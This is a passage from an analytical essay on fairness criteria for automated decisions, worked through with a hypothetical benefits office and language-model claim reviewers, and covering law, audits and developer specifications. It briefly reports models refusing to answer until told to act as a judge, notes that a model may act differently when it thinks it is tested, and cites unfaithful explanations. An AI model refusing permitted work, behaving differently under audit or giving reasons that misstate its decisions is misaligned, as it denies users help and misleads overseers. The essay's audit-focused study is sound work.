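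None of this repeals the three-step test, which is part of the statute. According to National Law Review, private plaintiffs and state agencies can still rely on it, and a growing number of states and cities require bias audits of automated hiring tools or apply their own disparate-impact standards. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows argues that the test remains one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for AI screening. She thinks the main question for any screening device is still whether it measures what the job requires.

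The dispute also affects how an employer may pursue the other criteria. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it, and lost in the Supreme Court. The office holds that even an action that looks neutral is discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. By that reasoning, an employer could not use a separate cut-off for each race to equalize error rates, which Hellman already thought unlawful. Even choosing one of two equally accurate models because it has a smaller gap might be risky. That is hard to reconcile with the statute's third step, under which an employer can be liable for refusing such an alternative.

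In the European Union, judges make more of these choices case by case. EU equality law also covers neutral practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the institution can justify them. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that the courts have mostly avoided fixed thresholds. Judges decide in each case which groups to compare, which statistics to accept and how large a disadvantage must be. Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength and think developers should not replace it with a metric built into software. They propose giving judges a common statistic, *conditional demographic disparity*, as evidence. To calculate it, an analyst sorts cases by facts that might legitimately explain a difference, which someone still has to choose, then checks whether the disadvantaged group makes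 up a larger share of the people turned down than of the people accepted.

The law can spare an employer from choosing a criterion, but only because a legislature, agency or court has already chosen one. Many newer proposals leave the choice open. Demirchyan found that American bills on AI forbid algorithmic discrimination without defining fairness, so a developer could pick a definition that its product satisfies, and a critic could pick one that it fails.

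### A flag that brings help and a flag that stops a payment

The benefits office can test the contextual approach on its own claims in two settings. In one, a flag leads to a ten-minute phone call offering help with the form, and in the other it suspends the payment. The table shows the results if the office keeps its current flags, or if it uses the same scores to equalize the error that matters most in each setting. Each cell gives the figure for A, then B.

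| Rule | Flags | Predictive value | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present flags, either setting | 500, 200 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5.9% | 20%, 50% |
| Calls: equal false negatives | 500, 680 | 80%, 38% | 20%, 62% | 20%, 20% |
| Calls: the same, with 700 calls in all | 365, 335 | 80%, 56% | 15%, 22% | 42%, 42% |
| Suspensions: equal false positives, fewer flags in A | 147, 200 | 80%, 80% | 5.9%, 5.9% | 76.5%, 50% |
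| Suspensions: equal false positives, more flags in B | 500, 320 | 80%, 57.5% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 42.5% |

The current flags disadvantage a different group in each setting. When a flag brings help, people in B with errors lose out, because the office misses a larger share of them. When a flag stops a payment, people in A with correct claims lose out, because the office flags a larger share of them. The disadvantaged group also changes if we compare selection rates, since B receives calls at 40% of A's rate, while A receives uninterrupted payments at 62.5% of B's rate. So the contextual approach is right that we cannot judge whether a list of flags is fair without knowing what the flags do.

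For the calls, the office could catch 80% of the errors in both groups by phoning another 480 people in B, of whom 96 have errors in their claims and 384 do not. The extra calls would violate predictive parity, and each of those 384 people would lose ten minutes as a result. This fits the suggestion in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that people may mind such disparities less when the intervention is meant to help.

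Equalizing the false negative rates does more harm if staff can make only the 700 calls they make now. They would have to move 135 calls from A to B, where the remaining claims are much less likely to contain errors. They would reach 27 more people with errors in B but 108 fewer in A, so the violation would now harm people who needed help. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes research on scarce resources that found the same tension between concentrating help on those most likely to need it and making it available to everyone.

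For the suspensions, the office could bring A's false positive rate down to B's by suspending a random 147 of the 500 claims in A that score 0.8. This spares 71 people in A with correct claims, and a flag is still right 80% of the time in both groups. But the office would stop payment on only 118 of A's 500 claims with errors, down from 400. Most of that cost falls on public funds. People in B whose claims contain errors, many of them innocent mistakes on the form, could also object, since half of them would lose their payments, compared with fewer than a quarter in A.

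Alternatively, the office could raise B's false positive rate to 20%. It would then suspend 96 more correct claims in B without sparing anyone in A, whereas the first rule protects 71 people with correct claims. Both rules satisfy the criterion usually recommended for punishment, so choosing a criterion to suit the setting does not settle what the office should do. The office must also choose the rate at which to equalize.

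### Adding the settings together

The office might meet a different criterion in each setting and still have to account for its work as a whole. Suppose that in one setting it sends flags to a charity that decides whom to phone. The charity needs a flag to mean the same in both groups, so the office keeps its present flags. In the other setting the office suspends payments itself, and better evidence about B's claims lets it bring both error rates to 20% in each group. Each setting has 1,000 claims from each group, with the usual base rates.

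| | A, each setting and combined | B, flags for the charity | B, suspensions | B, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 400 each, 800 combined | 160 | 256 | 416 |
| Mistaken flags | 100 each, 200 combined | 40 | 136 | 176 |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% | 65.3% | 70.3% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5.9% | 20% | 12.9% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% | 20% | 35% |

B matches A on the office's chosen criterion in each setting, but on neither criterion in the combined figures. Each combined rate for B is a weighted average of its rates in the two settings, so a gap in one setting remains in the combined rate unless the other setting has an opposite gap. The office could try to arrange opposite gaps, but it would violate the chosen criterion in at least one setting. It also could not make the combined figures satisfy both criteria, because the combined base rates still differ,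 at 50% and 32%.

How much this matters depends on whether it makes sense to combine the error rates from the two settings. A mistaken flag takes ten minutes of a person's time in one and costs a month's rent in the other. If a wrongful suspension is 100 times as bad as an unneeded call, a person with a correct claim in both settings can expect harm equal to 20.2 calls in A and about 20.1 in B, so the gap almost disappears when measured by harm. If the office had instead used equal error rates for the calls and its present flags for the suspensions, the expected harm would have been 20.2 in A and about 6.1 in B. Choosing the criterion by context therefore did what its defenders want, but the combined error rates don't show this because they count a call and a suspension equally.

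The objection is stronger when the stakes are similar. If both settings led to suspensions, perhaps of housing and childcare benefits, a person in A with two correct claims would face an average of 0.4 wrongful suspensions, and a person in B would face 0.26. The office would then need a reason why one benefit calls for equal error rates and the other does not.

### Dividing cases more finely

Another version of the contextual approach has the office divide cases by kind and treat each kind as a separate context. If two groups have different base rates overall but the same base rate within each kind of case, both criteria could hold in every context, because equal base rates are one of the theorem's exceptions.

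Suppose that in both groups, 60% of claims from people with varying incomes contain an error, compared with 20% of claims from people with steady incomes. Varying incomes are more common in group A. A new reviewer flags claims with the following results.

| | Varying income, A | Varying income, B | Steady income, A | Steady income, B | All, A | All, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 750 | 300 | 250 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
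| Claims with errors | 450 | 180 | 50 | 140 | 500 | 320 |
| Correct flags | 360 | 144 | 20 | 56 | 380 | 200 |
| Mistaken flags | 60 | 24 | 10 | 28 | 70 | 52 |
| Predictive value | 85.7% | 85.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 14% | 7.6% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 24% | 37.5% |

A and B match on every measure within each kind of claim but on none in the totals, because A has more of the claims that are hard to judge correctly without flagging honest people. A person in A with a correct claim is almost twice as likely to be flagged as one in B. If the reviewer had the same error rates for both kinds of claim, say 20% for each kind of error, A and B would have the same overall error rates. But the overall predictive value would be 80% in A and 65.3% in B, the same as when the office gave B the same error rates as A without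 dividing the claims.

The defender can answer that, whatever the totals for each group, claimants with the same type of income are treated the same in A and B. The reviewer flags 56% of varying-income claims and 12% of steady-income claims in both groups. Conditional demographic disparity, the statistic that Wachter and colleagues recommend, would also show no problem if a judge accepted income type as an explanation.

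Whether income type is a good enough explanation is a moral question. It might be good enough if varying incomes simply make the form harder to complete. But if employers offer people in A mostly casual work because of their group, dividing cases by income type hides part of what those people are complaining about. An office that can choose how to divide cases can also look for a division that makes its figures match. Taken far enough, that search could sort people by their outcomes, which amounts to perfect prediction, and every context would have a base rate of zero or one.

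### When one decision belongs to several settings

Choosing a criterion by context requires a way to separate one context from another, but institutions often use the same score for several purposes. Demirchyan describes judges and parole boards using risk scores for sentence length and early release as well as pretrial release. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* discusses the work of the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, who would have courts treat high risk as a sign that someone needs support. One judge could then detain a person for the same score that leads another judge to offer help.

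Flags that suit one setting can do harm in another. Suppose the benefits office draws up its list for helpful calls with equal false negative rates, aiming to help people in B. The list has 500 people in A and 680 in B. A year later, a new manager suspends payments to everyone on a list made the same way. In B, 62% of people with correct claims lose their payments, compared with 20% in A.

The office could avoid this by passing on calibrated scores and letting each team set its own cut-offs, in line with Beigang's split between prediction and allocation. The suspension team could then equalize false positives and the helpline could equalize false negatives, but only if the law let them treat the same score differently in A and B. Otherwise, a single cut-off between the two scores would give both teams the same flags as now.

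A single decision can also help and punish at once. A child-welfare investigation may bring support to a family or lead to the removal of a child. At the benefits office, a flag might suspend the payment until an official visits the claimant at home and corrects the form. Flagged claimants whose claims are correct lose money and gain nothing, which is a reason to equalize false positive rates. Those whose claims contain errors avoid a growing debt, which is a reason to equalize false negative rates. The visiting official wants to know how seriously to take a flag, which is a reason for predictive parity. All three reasons apply to the same flags, but they cannot all be satisfied. The partly random rule described earlier would equalize both error rates but would not achieve predictive parity. Describing the context more closely will not resolve the conflict, because the context itself supports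 all three criteria.

Legal boundaries can overlap too. Demirchyan warns that states might pass laws with incompatible definitions of fairness, making it impossible to comply with all of them. A company could use different cut-offs in each state if each law covered only that state's residents, but not if two laws applied to the same decision, as might happen when an employer in one state hires someone who lives in another.

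An institution may also have an interest in how it describes its decisions. If the office called a suspension a "verification pause", it could present the suspension as a service and judge it by false negatives. To prevent this, a regulator would have to look at what happens to people after a flag and decide which effects count.

### Is a justified choice a failure?

Defenders of choosing by context can accept most of this and deny that it counts against their view. Borderline cases don't make the clear cases doubtful, and having drawbacks doesn't make a choice a mistake. A criminal court that demands proof beyond reasonable doubt acquits some guilty people, and most lawyers would still defend the standard. Likewise, an office does nothing wrong if it phones 384 people in B who didn't need a call so that people with errors in B are as likely to get help as those in A.

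This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the theorem makes every decision-maker unfair, but it does not show that the conflict disappears once each context has its proper criterion. In every row of the help-or-suspend table, at least one measure differs between A and B, and particular people are worse off because of it. The office's reasons for choosing a criterion explain why it accepted that difference, but they also have to be good enough to offer to those people. "We wanted to reach more people who needed help" is a good answer to someone who lost ten minutes, but a poor one to someone in A who needed a call and did not get one because the office had moved it to B.

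Choosing the criterion by context also leaves open who should choose. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* mentions experiments by Srivastava and colleagues that asked non-experts what they considered fair, and a tool by Yu and colleagues that lets designers explore the trade-offs. It suggests that democratic debate can settle such questions for public bodies, but says the route is less clear for private companies. Public debate can settle the choice only if people know that someone is making it, but a decision-maker, including a language model, may favour one criterion without saying so.

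Facts about the setting, such as what happens to people who are flagged and how scarce help is, can give an office strong reasons to prefer one criterion. But when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, the office still has to choose between the criteria. It also has to decide what error rate the groups should share and which cases to treat as alike.

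## Does a language model's judgment avoid the choice or hide it?

When a formula flags every score above a cut-off, the choice is visible because anyone who knows the cut-off can work out how the two kinds of mistake are weighted. If a mistaken flag is w times as bad as a missed error, a reviewer trying to minimize harm should flag a claim when the probability of an error exceeds w/(1 + w). A cut-off of 0.5 therefore implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, and a cut-off of 0.8 implies that a mistaken flag is four times as bad.

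A language model that reads the whole file and answers "flag" or "don't flag" also gives relative weights to mistaken flags and missed errors, but nobody has written those weights down. An instruction to flag claims that are "likely" to contain an error doesn't specify whether 51% is likely enough. We can only infer the model's cut-off from many decisions. Suppose that, in both groups, half of the claims with one kind of file contain an error and 70% of those with another kind do. If the model flags most claims of the second kind and few of the first, its implied cut-off is between 0.5 and 0.7, so it treats a mistaken flag as between 1 and 2.3 times as bad as a missed error. If it does this for the other group but flags most claims of both kinds from B, it is harsher on B because it uses a lower cut-off.

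The choice between calibration and equal error rates is even harder to see in a single case. To equalize the benefits office's error rates, the partly random rule flags 64 claims in B that score only 0.2. Nothing in those files distinguishes them from the 736 it passes. The rule flags them because of the totals for A and B, which a model reviewing one claim at a time doesn't have. The model's flags may come closer to predictive parity or to equal error rates, depending on whether it accounts for how rare errors are in B, without anyone at the office having chosen either.

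### Recovering the choice from the decisions

An auditor can find out by experiment which balance a model strikes. The auditor starts with a set of claims that staff have already checked, including a random sample of previously unflagged claims. The model reviews each claim several times, with the prompt the office uses. The auditor counts correct and mistaken flags in each group, then changes one thing at a time, such as the stated purpose of a flag or the wording of an instruction, and runs the same claims again.

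In their study of language models and COMPAS, Mallari and colleagues ran every experiment three times and reported the results by race. The models' answers changed with the prompt even though the defendants' conduct stayed the same. Stating the defendant's race made GPT-4o more accurate for white and Hispanic defendants but not for Black defendants, whereas it made Llama 3.2 more accurate for Black defendants. When the prompt included a photograph, GPT-4o refused to answer in the vast majority of cases until they added a line telling it to act as a judge. Their instruction against discrimination, described earlier, also changed how many people the models flagged.

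At the benefits office, such an audit might produce the following results. The figures are invented, and each cell gives A, then B.

| What the prompt tells the model about a flag | Flags | Predictive value | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500, 200 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5.9% | 20%, 50% |
| It suspends the payment | 340, 264 | 80%, 65% | 13.5%, 13.5% | 46%, 46% |
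| It leads to a helpful phone call | 500, 680 | 80%, 38% | 20%, 62% | 20%, 20% |

With no purpose stated, the model achieves predictive parity. When a flag suspends the payment, it achieves equal error rates, and when a flag brings help, it equalizes only the false negative rates. A real model would rarely match any criterion exactly, but smaller shifts matter too. Depending on one line of the prompt, the number of correct claims flagged in B is 40, about 91 or 424. A defender of contextual judgment might approve of all three rows, but the office would still have adopted three different policies without discussing any of them.

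The audit needs many claims. With 1,000 from each group, the 14-point gap in false positive rates in the first row has a margin of error of about 4 points. With 100 from each group, the margin is about 12 points, so the auditor could barely tell the gap from zero. Running the model more often on the same claims would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from which claims are in the sample.

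### The case for trained judgment

Some developers prefer judgment to rules. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reported that Anthropic was moving away from training its model Claude to follow a simple list. The replacement document, which Anthropic uses in training, explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. Clear rules are more predictable and transparent than judgment, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate. But they don't cover every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Good judgment can adapt to new situations, but it is harder to evaluate.

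Askell and colleagues generally favour judgment because they consider Claude capable of using it as an experienced professional would, and because they think unexplained rules can have side effects in training. A model taught to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that doesn't help the person, might come to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

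A version of this argument applies directly to fairness. Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* describes a screening tool that Amazon abandoned after it marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's tennis". It warns that developers who react by making models blind to groups can produce tools that cannot tell membership of a "Women in STEM" group from that of a "Men in STEM" group. A model may need to recognize when a difference between groups matters, and a short rule may not identify those cases in advance. At the benefits office, a model with good judgment might see that a late form means little when the claimant had to find a translator.

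That would improve the evidence and could reduce mistakes in both groups. It would not settle how to divide the remaining mistakes, because the theorem applies however a model reaches its decisions. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment, but they prefer rules when errors are severe enough that predictability and ease of evaluation become critical, or when there is reason to doubt that individual judgment is robust enough. Suspending thousands of people's benefits seems to fit that description, so using an explicit criterion for this kind of decision is compatible with their view.

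### What the developers' documents ask for

The January 2026 constitution lists, in no particular order, values that Claude must weigh, including "equal and fair treatment of all individuals". It doesn't specify a statistical criterion for fairness between groups. The list also includes the protection of vulnerable groups, which could conflict with equal treatment at the benefits office. Giving the same answer to the same evidence favours a single cut-off, but protecting honest claimants in A from frequent mistaken flags favours different cut-offs for different groups.

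Under the constitution, Claude must also never facilitate illegal discrimination against users, even if the business deploying it asks it to. A claimant whose file the model reads is usually not a user, because the user is the official who submits the file. The claimant would have to rely on the constitution's broader provisions about the law and harm to third parties.

The word "calibrated" does appear, in an honesty norm that Claude should express no more and no less confidence than the evidence supports. This norm concerns Claude's own statements and does not require anyone to compare groups. It might still favour calibration over equal error rates, because a model that gave honest probabilities and had good evidence about both groups would produce calibrated scores. If the office asked only for a yes or no, the norm would not determine the cut-off.

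Askell and colleagues observe that Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices" because so many people send it messages. They suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. A reviewer could likewise imagine 1,000 claims with the same file. That would help it decide whether the file justifies a flag, but it would not reveal the error rates for A and B, which also depend on how many claims of every other kind each group submits.

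OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on stated defaults, many of which developers and users can override. OpenAI argues that a model could in theory derive many answers from higher-level principles, but doing so as it responds is impractical and makes its behaviour less predictable. The *Model Spec*'s three general principles concern helpfulness and freedom, minimizing harm, and sensible defaults. None is a statistical criterion. In its examples on affirmative action, a related moral dispute, the model describes both sides and takes neither unless a developer instructs it otherwise.

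Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule headed "Uphold fairness" in the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. People on either side of the COMPAS dispute could have accepted that heading. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention fairness among the changes listed for the December 2025 and August 2026 updates.

It would be odd for either company to impose one criterion on every use of a general-purpose model, because the reasons for each criterion depend so much on the setting. But while a model can stay neutral when someone asks about affirmative action by describing both sides, it cannot stay neutral that way when it reviews 2,000 claims, because whichever claims it flags, the result is a particular set of error rates.

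Language models also differ in how they resolve open questions. Researchers at Anthropic generated more than 300,000 scenarios involving trade-offs between values and scored how strongly each model's response favoured a value, from 0 to 6. At least two models differed meaningfully in over 220,000 scenarios, and in more than 70,000 the differences were much larger, with some models favouring a value that others opposed. In one case, Claude Opus 4's response strongly favoured pricing based on equity, while GPT-4.1's emphasized profit. Scenarios built around trade-offs probably produce more disagreement than ordinary requests. Still, an office that switches models may also change its policy on fairness.

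### Treatment that varies with the setting

Experiments suggest that how language models treat groups can depend on what a decision is for, even when nobody asks them to make that distinction. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American policy institute, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in 24 kinds of decision. Half of the decisions were about who should get something good, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and half were about who should get something bad, such as a layoff or an eviction.

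Each pair of files appeared twice, with the names and stated genders swapped the second time, so both genders had the same files overall. The models chose women in 56.4% of nearly 24,000 favourable decisions and 48.7% of a similar number of unfavourable ones. Rozado considers the imbalance in unfavourable decisions mostly inconsequential.

Because the files were swapped between the man and the woman, a model that always followed the file would choose each of them once per pair. To choose women 56.4% of the time, the models must have chosen the woman both times in at least 12.8% of pairs, or about one in eight. Removing the stated gender but keeping the names reduced women's share to 54.1%. The preference for women also varied among the favourable decisions, and was not statistically significant in the two medical ones, on organ transplants and the order of treatment.

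The results for ethnicity were weaker. White candidates were slightly less likely to be chosen for favourable outcomes, and this difference disappeared when Rozado removed the stated ethnicity. There was no significant difference for unfavourable outcomes.

This test examines how the decisions were made. The files had no later outcomes to check the choices against, so the test cannot measure calibration or error rates. Language models also wrote the files. The favourable and unfavourable decisions involved different documents, so the contrast could come partly from the subject matter. An auditor at the benefits office could avoid this problem by presenting identical files and changing only the consequence of a flag.

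Some of what looks like a policy may also result from how the candidates are presented. In the favourable gender experiments, the models chose the first person listed 57.2% of the time, a larger imbalance than for gender. Rozado recommends averaging several runs with the order shuffled. The report also cites earlier work in which models came closer to equal treatment when they assessed candidates one at a time, as a benefits reviewer would.

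### Whether written reasons reveal the choice

A language model can explain each decision, which a formula with 91 variables cannot easily do. If the explanation were reliable, an auditor might find the implied choice by reading it. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) asked seven language models to assess the risk of rearrest from the transcripts of 113 parole hearings, and tested both their predictions and their explanations. They compared the language models with a statistical model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables.

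OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed the statistical model, although nobody had trained it on arrest outcomes for the task. This is notable because seventy years of research had found that statistical methods predict better than expert judgment. It supports the idea that a model can use a transcript to find useful evidence that administrative records lack. But the reasons GPT-5 gave did not reliably explain its predictions. A parole board that relied on those reasons could have better predictions but misunderstand how the model made them.

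Better overall prediction also doesn't determine how the errors are distributed between groups, and 113 hearings are too few to measure that reliably. Even if the hearings were split equally between two groups, and each group equally between people who were and were not rearrested, there would be only about 28 people in each of the four categories. With error rates around 30%, the estimated difference between the groups' error rates would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points.

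Even perfectly reliable reasons would not be enough to establish whether error rates are equal across groups. "The deposit is unexplained" may be the true reason for flagging a claim in A and a claim in B, but the auditor cannot learn from it how many honest claimants in each group have unexplained deposits. Reasons can help a claimant challenge a decision and can expose an improper use of group membership. To compare error rates, the auditor still has to count how many honest claimants were flagged in each group.

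### Human officials also choose implicitly

An official who reads files without a written cut-off has an implied one too. Two officials may have different cut-offs, and neither may be able to state their own. So it would be unfair to object to a language model merely for leaving the weights unstated if the alternative is officials who do the same.

An office can learn more about its balance of errors, and sooner, by testing a model than by testing its staff. An auditor can run the same 2,000 claims through the model under ten different instructions, and earlier answers won't affect later ones if each run starts afresh. An official who saw the same files ten times would remember some of them, and might get tired or guess the purpose of the exercise.

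This advantage depends on the model behaving the same way in the audit as in use. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, but training can't guarantee that it will. The office can check by comparing the audit with a sample of real decisions. It would also need a new audit if it changed the model or the prompt.

One model that reviews every claim applies its own tendency, whether harsh or lenient, to all of them. If 20 officials each have their own cut-off, a claimant may still get a harsh official, but the unusually harsh and unusually lenient officials partly balance out in the totals. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about mistakes, which can compound or repeat across conversations. Being able to test a model therefore matters more, but it protects claimants only if somebody runs the tests and acts on the results.

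### A criterion set openly or left to the model

The office can use a model to read the files and still make the choice itself. It could ask the model for the probability that each claim contains an error, check that these scores are calibrated in A and in B, and then apply a published rule for turning scores into flags. The office would decide how to weigh the mistakes when it set that rule. If it wanted equal error rates, it would have to calculate the cut-offs from the totals for each group, because a model reading one file lacks the information to equalize them.

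The developers' documents allow for this. Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow a business's instructions when there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, within legal and ethical limits, and OpenAI similarly gives wide latitude to developers who build on its models. But a model may not follow the instructions it is given. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own specifications, using models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow its specification. When a criterion is stated, an auditor can test whether the model follows it, rather than only describe what the model did.

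OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that public clarity about a model's behaviour matters for fairness, because people need to understand how AI treats them. If the office publishes its rule, an honest claimant in A can object to the higher rate of mistaken flags there, and the office has to defend it. But if the model makes the choice, the office can offer only the model's reasons for that claimant's file. Rozado warns that institutions could use AI as cover for discrimination while avoiding accountability. Separate cut-offs for A and B may be unlawful, and an office could avoid an argument about them by keeping a model whose unexplained judgments happen to have the same effect.

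A published rule may suit most claims but produce an absurd result in a few, and the argument for judgment is strongest in those few. The office could let the model recommend exceptions and have an official approve them, but the exceptions would also affect the balance between groups. Suppose the office waived 50 flags in each group, and the waived flags were as reliable as the rest. That would be a tenth of the flags in A and a quarter of those in B. The false positive rate would fall from 20% to 18% in A and from 5.9% to 4.4% in B. An honest claimant in A, who was 3.4 times as likely to be flagged as one in B before the waivers, would be 4.1 times as likely after them. The office would therefore have to count the exceptions by group as well, even if each one looked sensible on its own.
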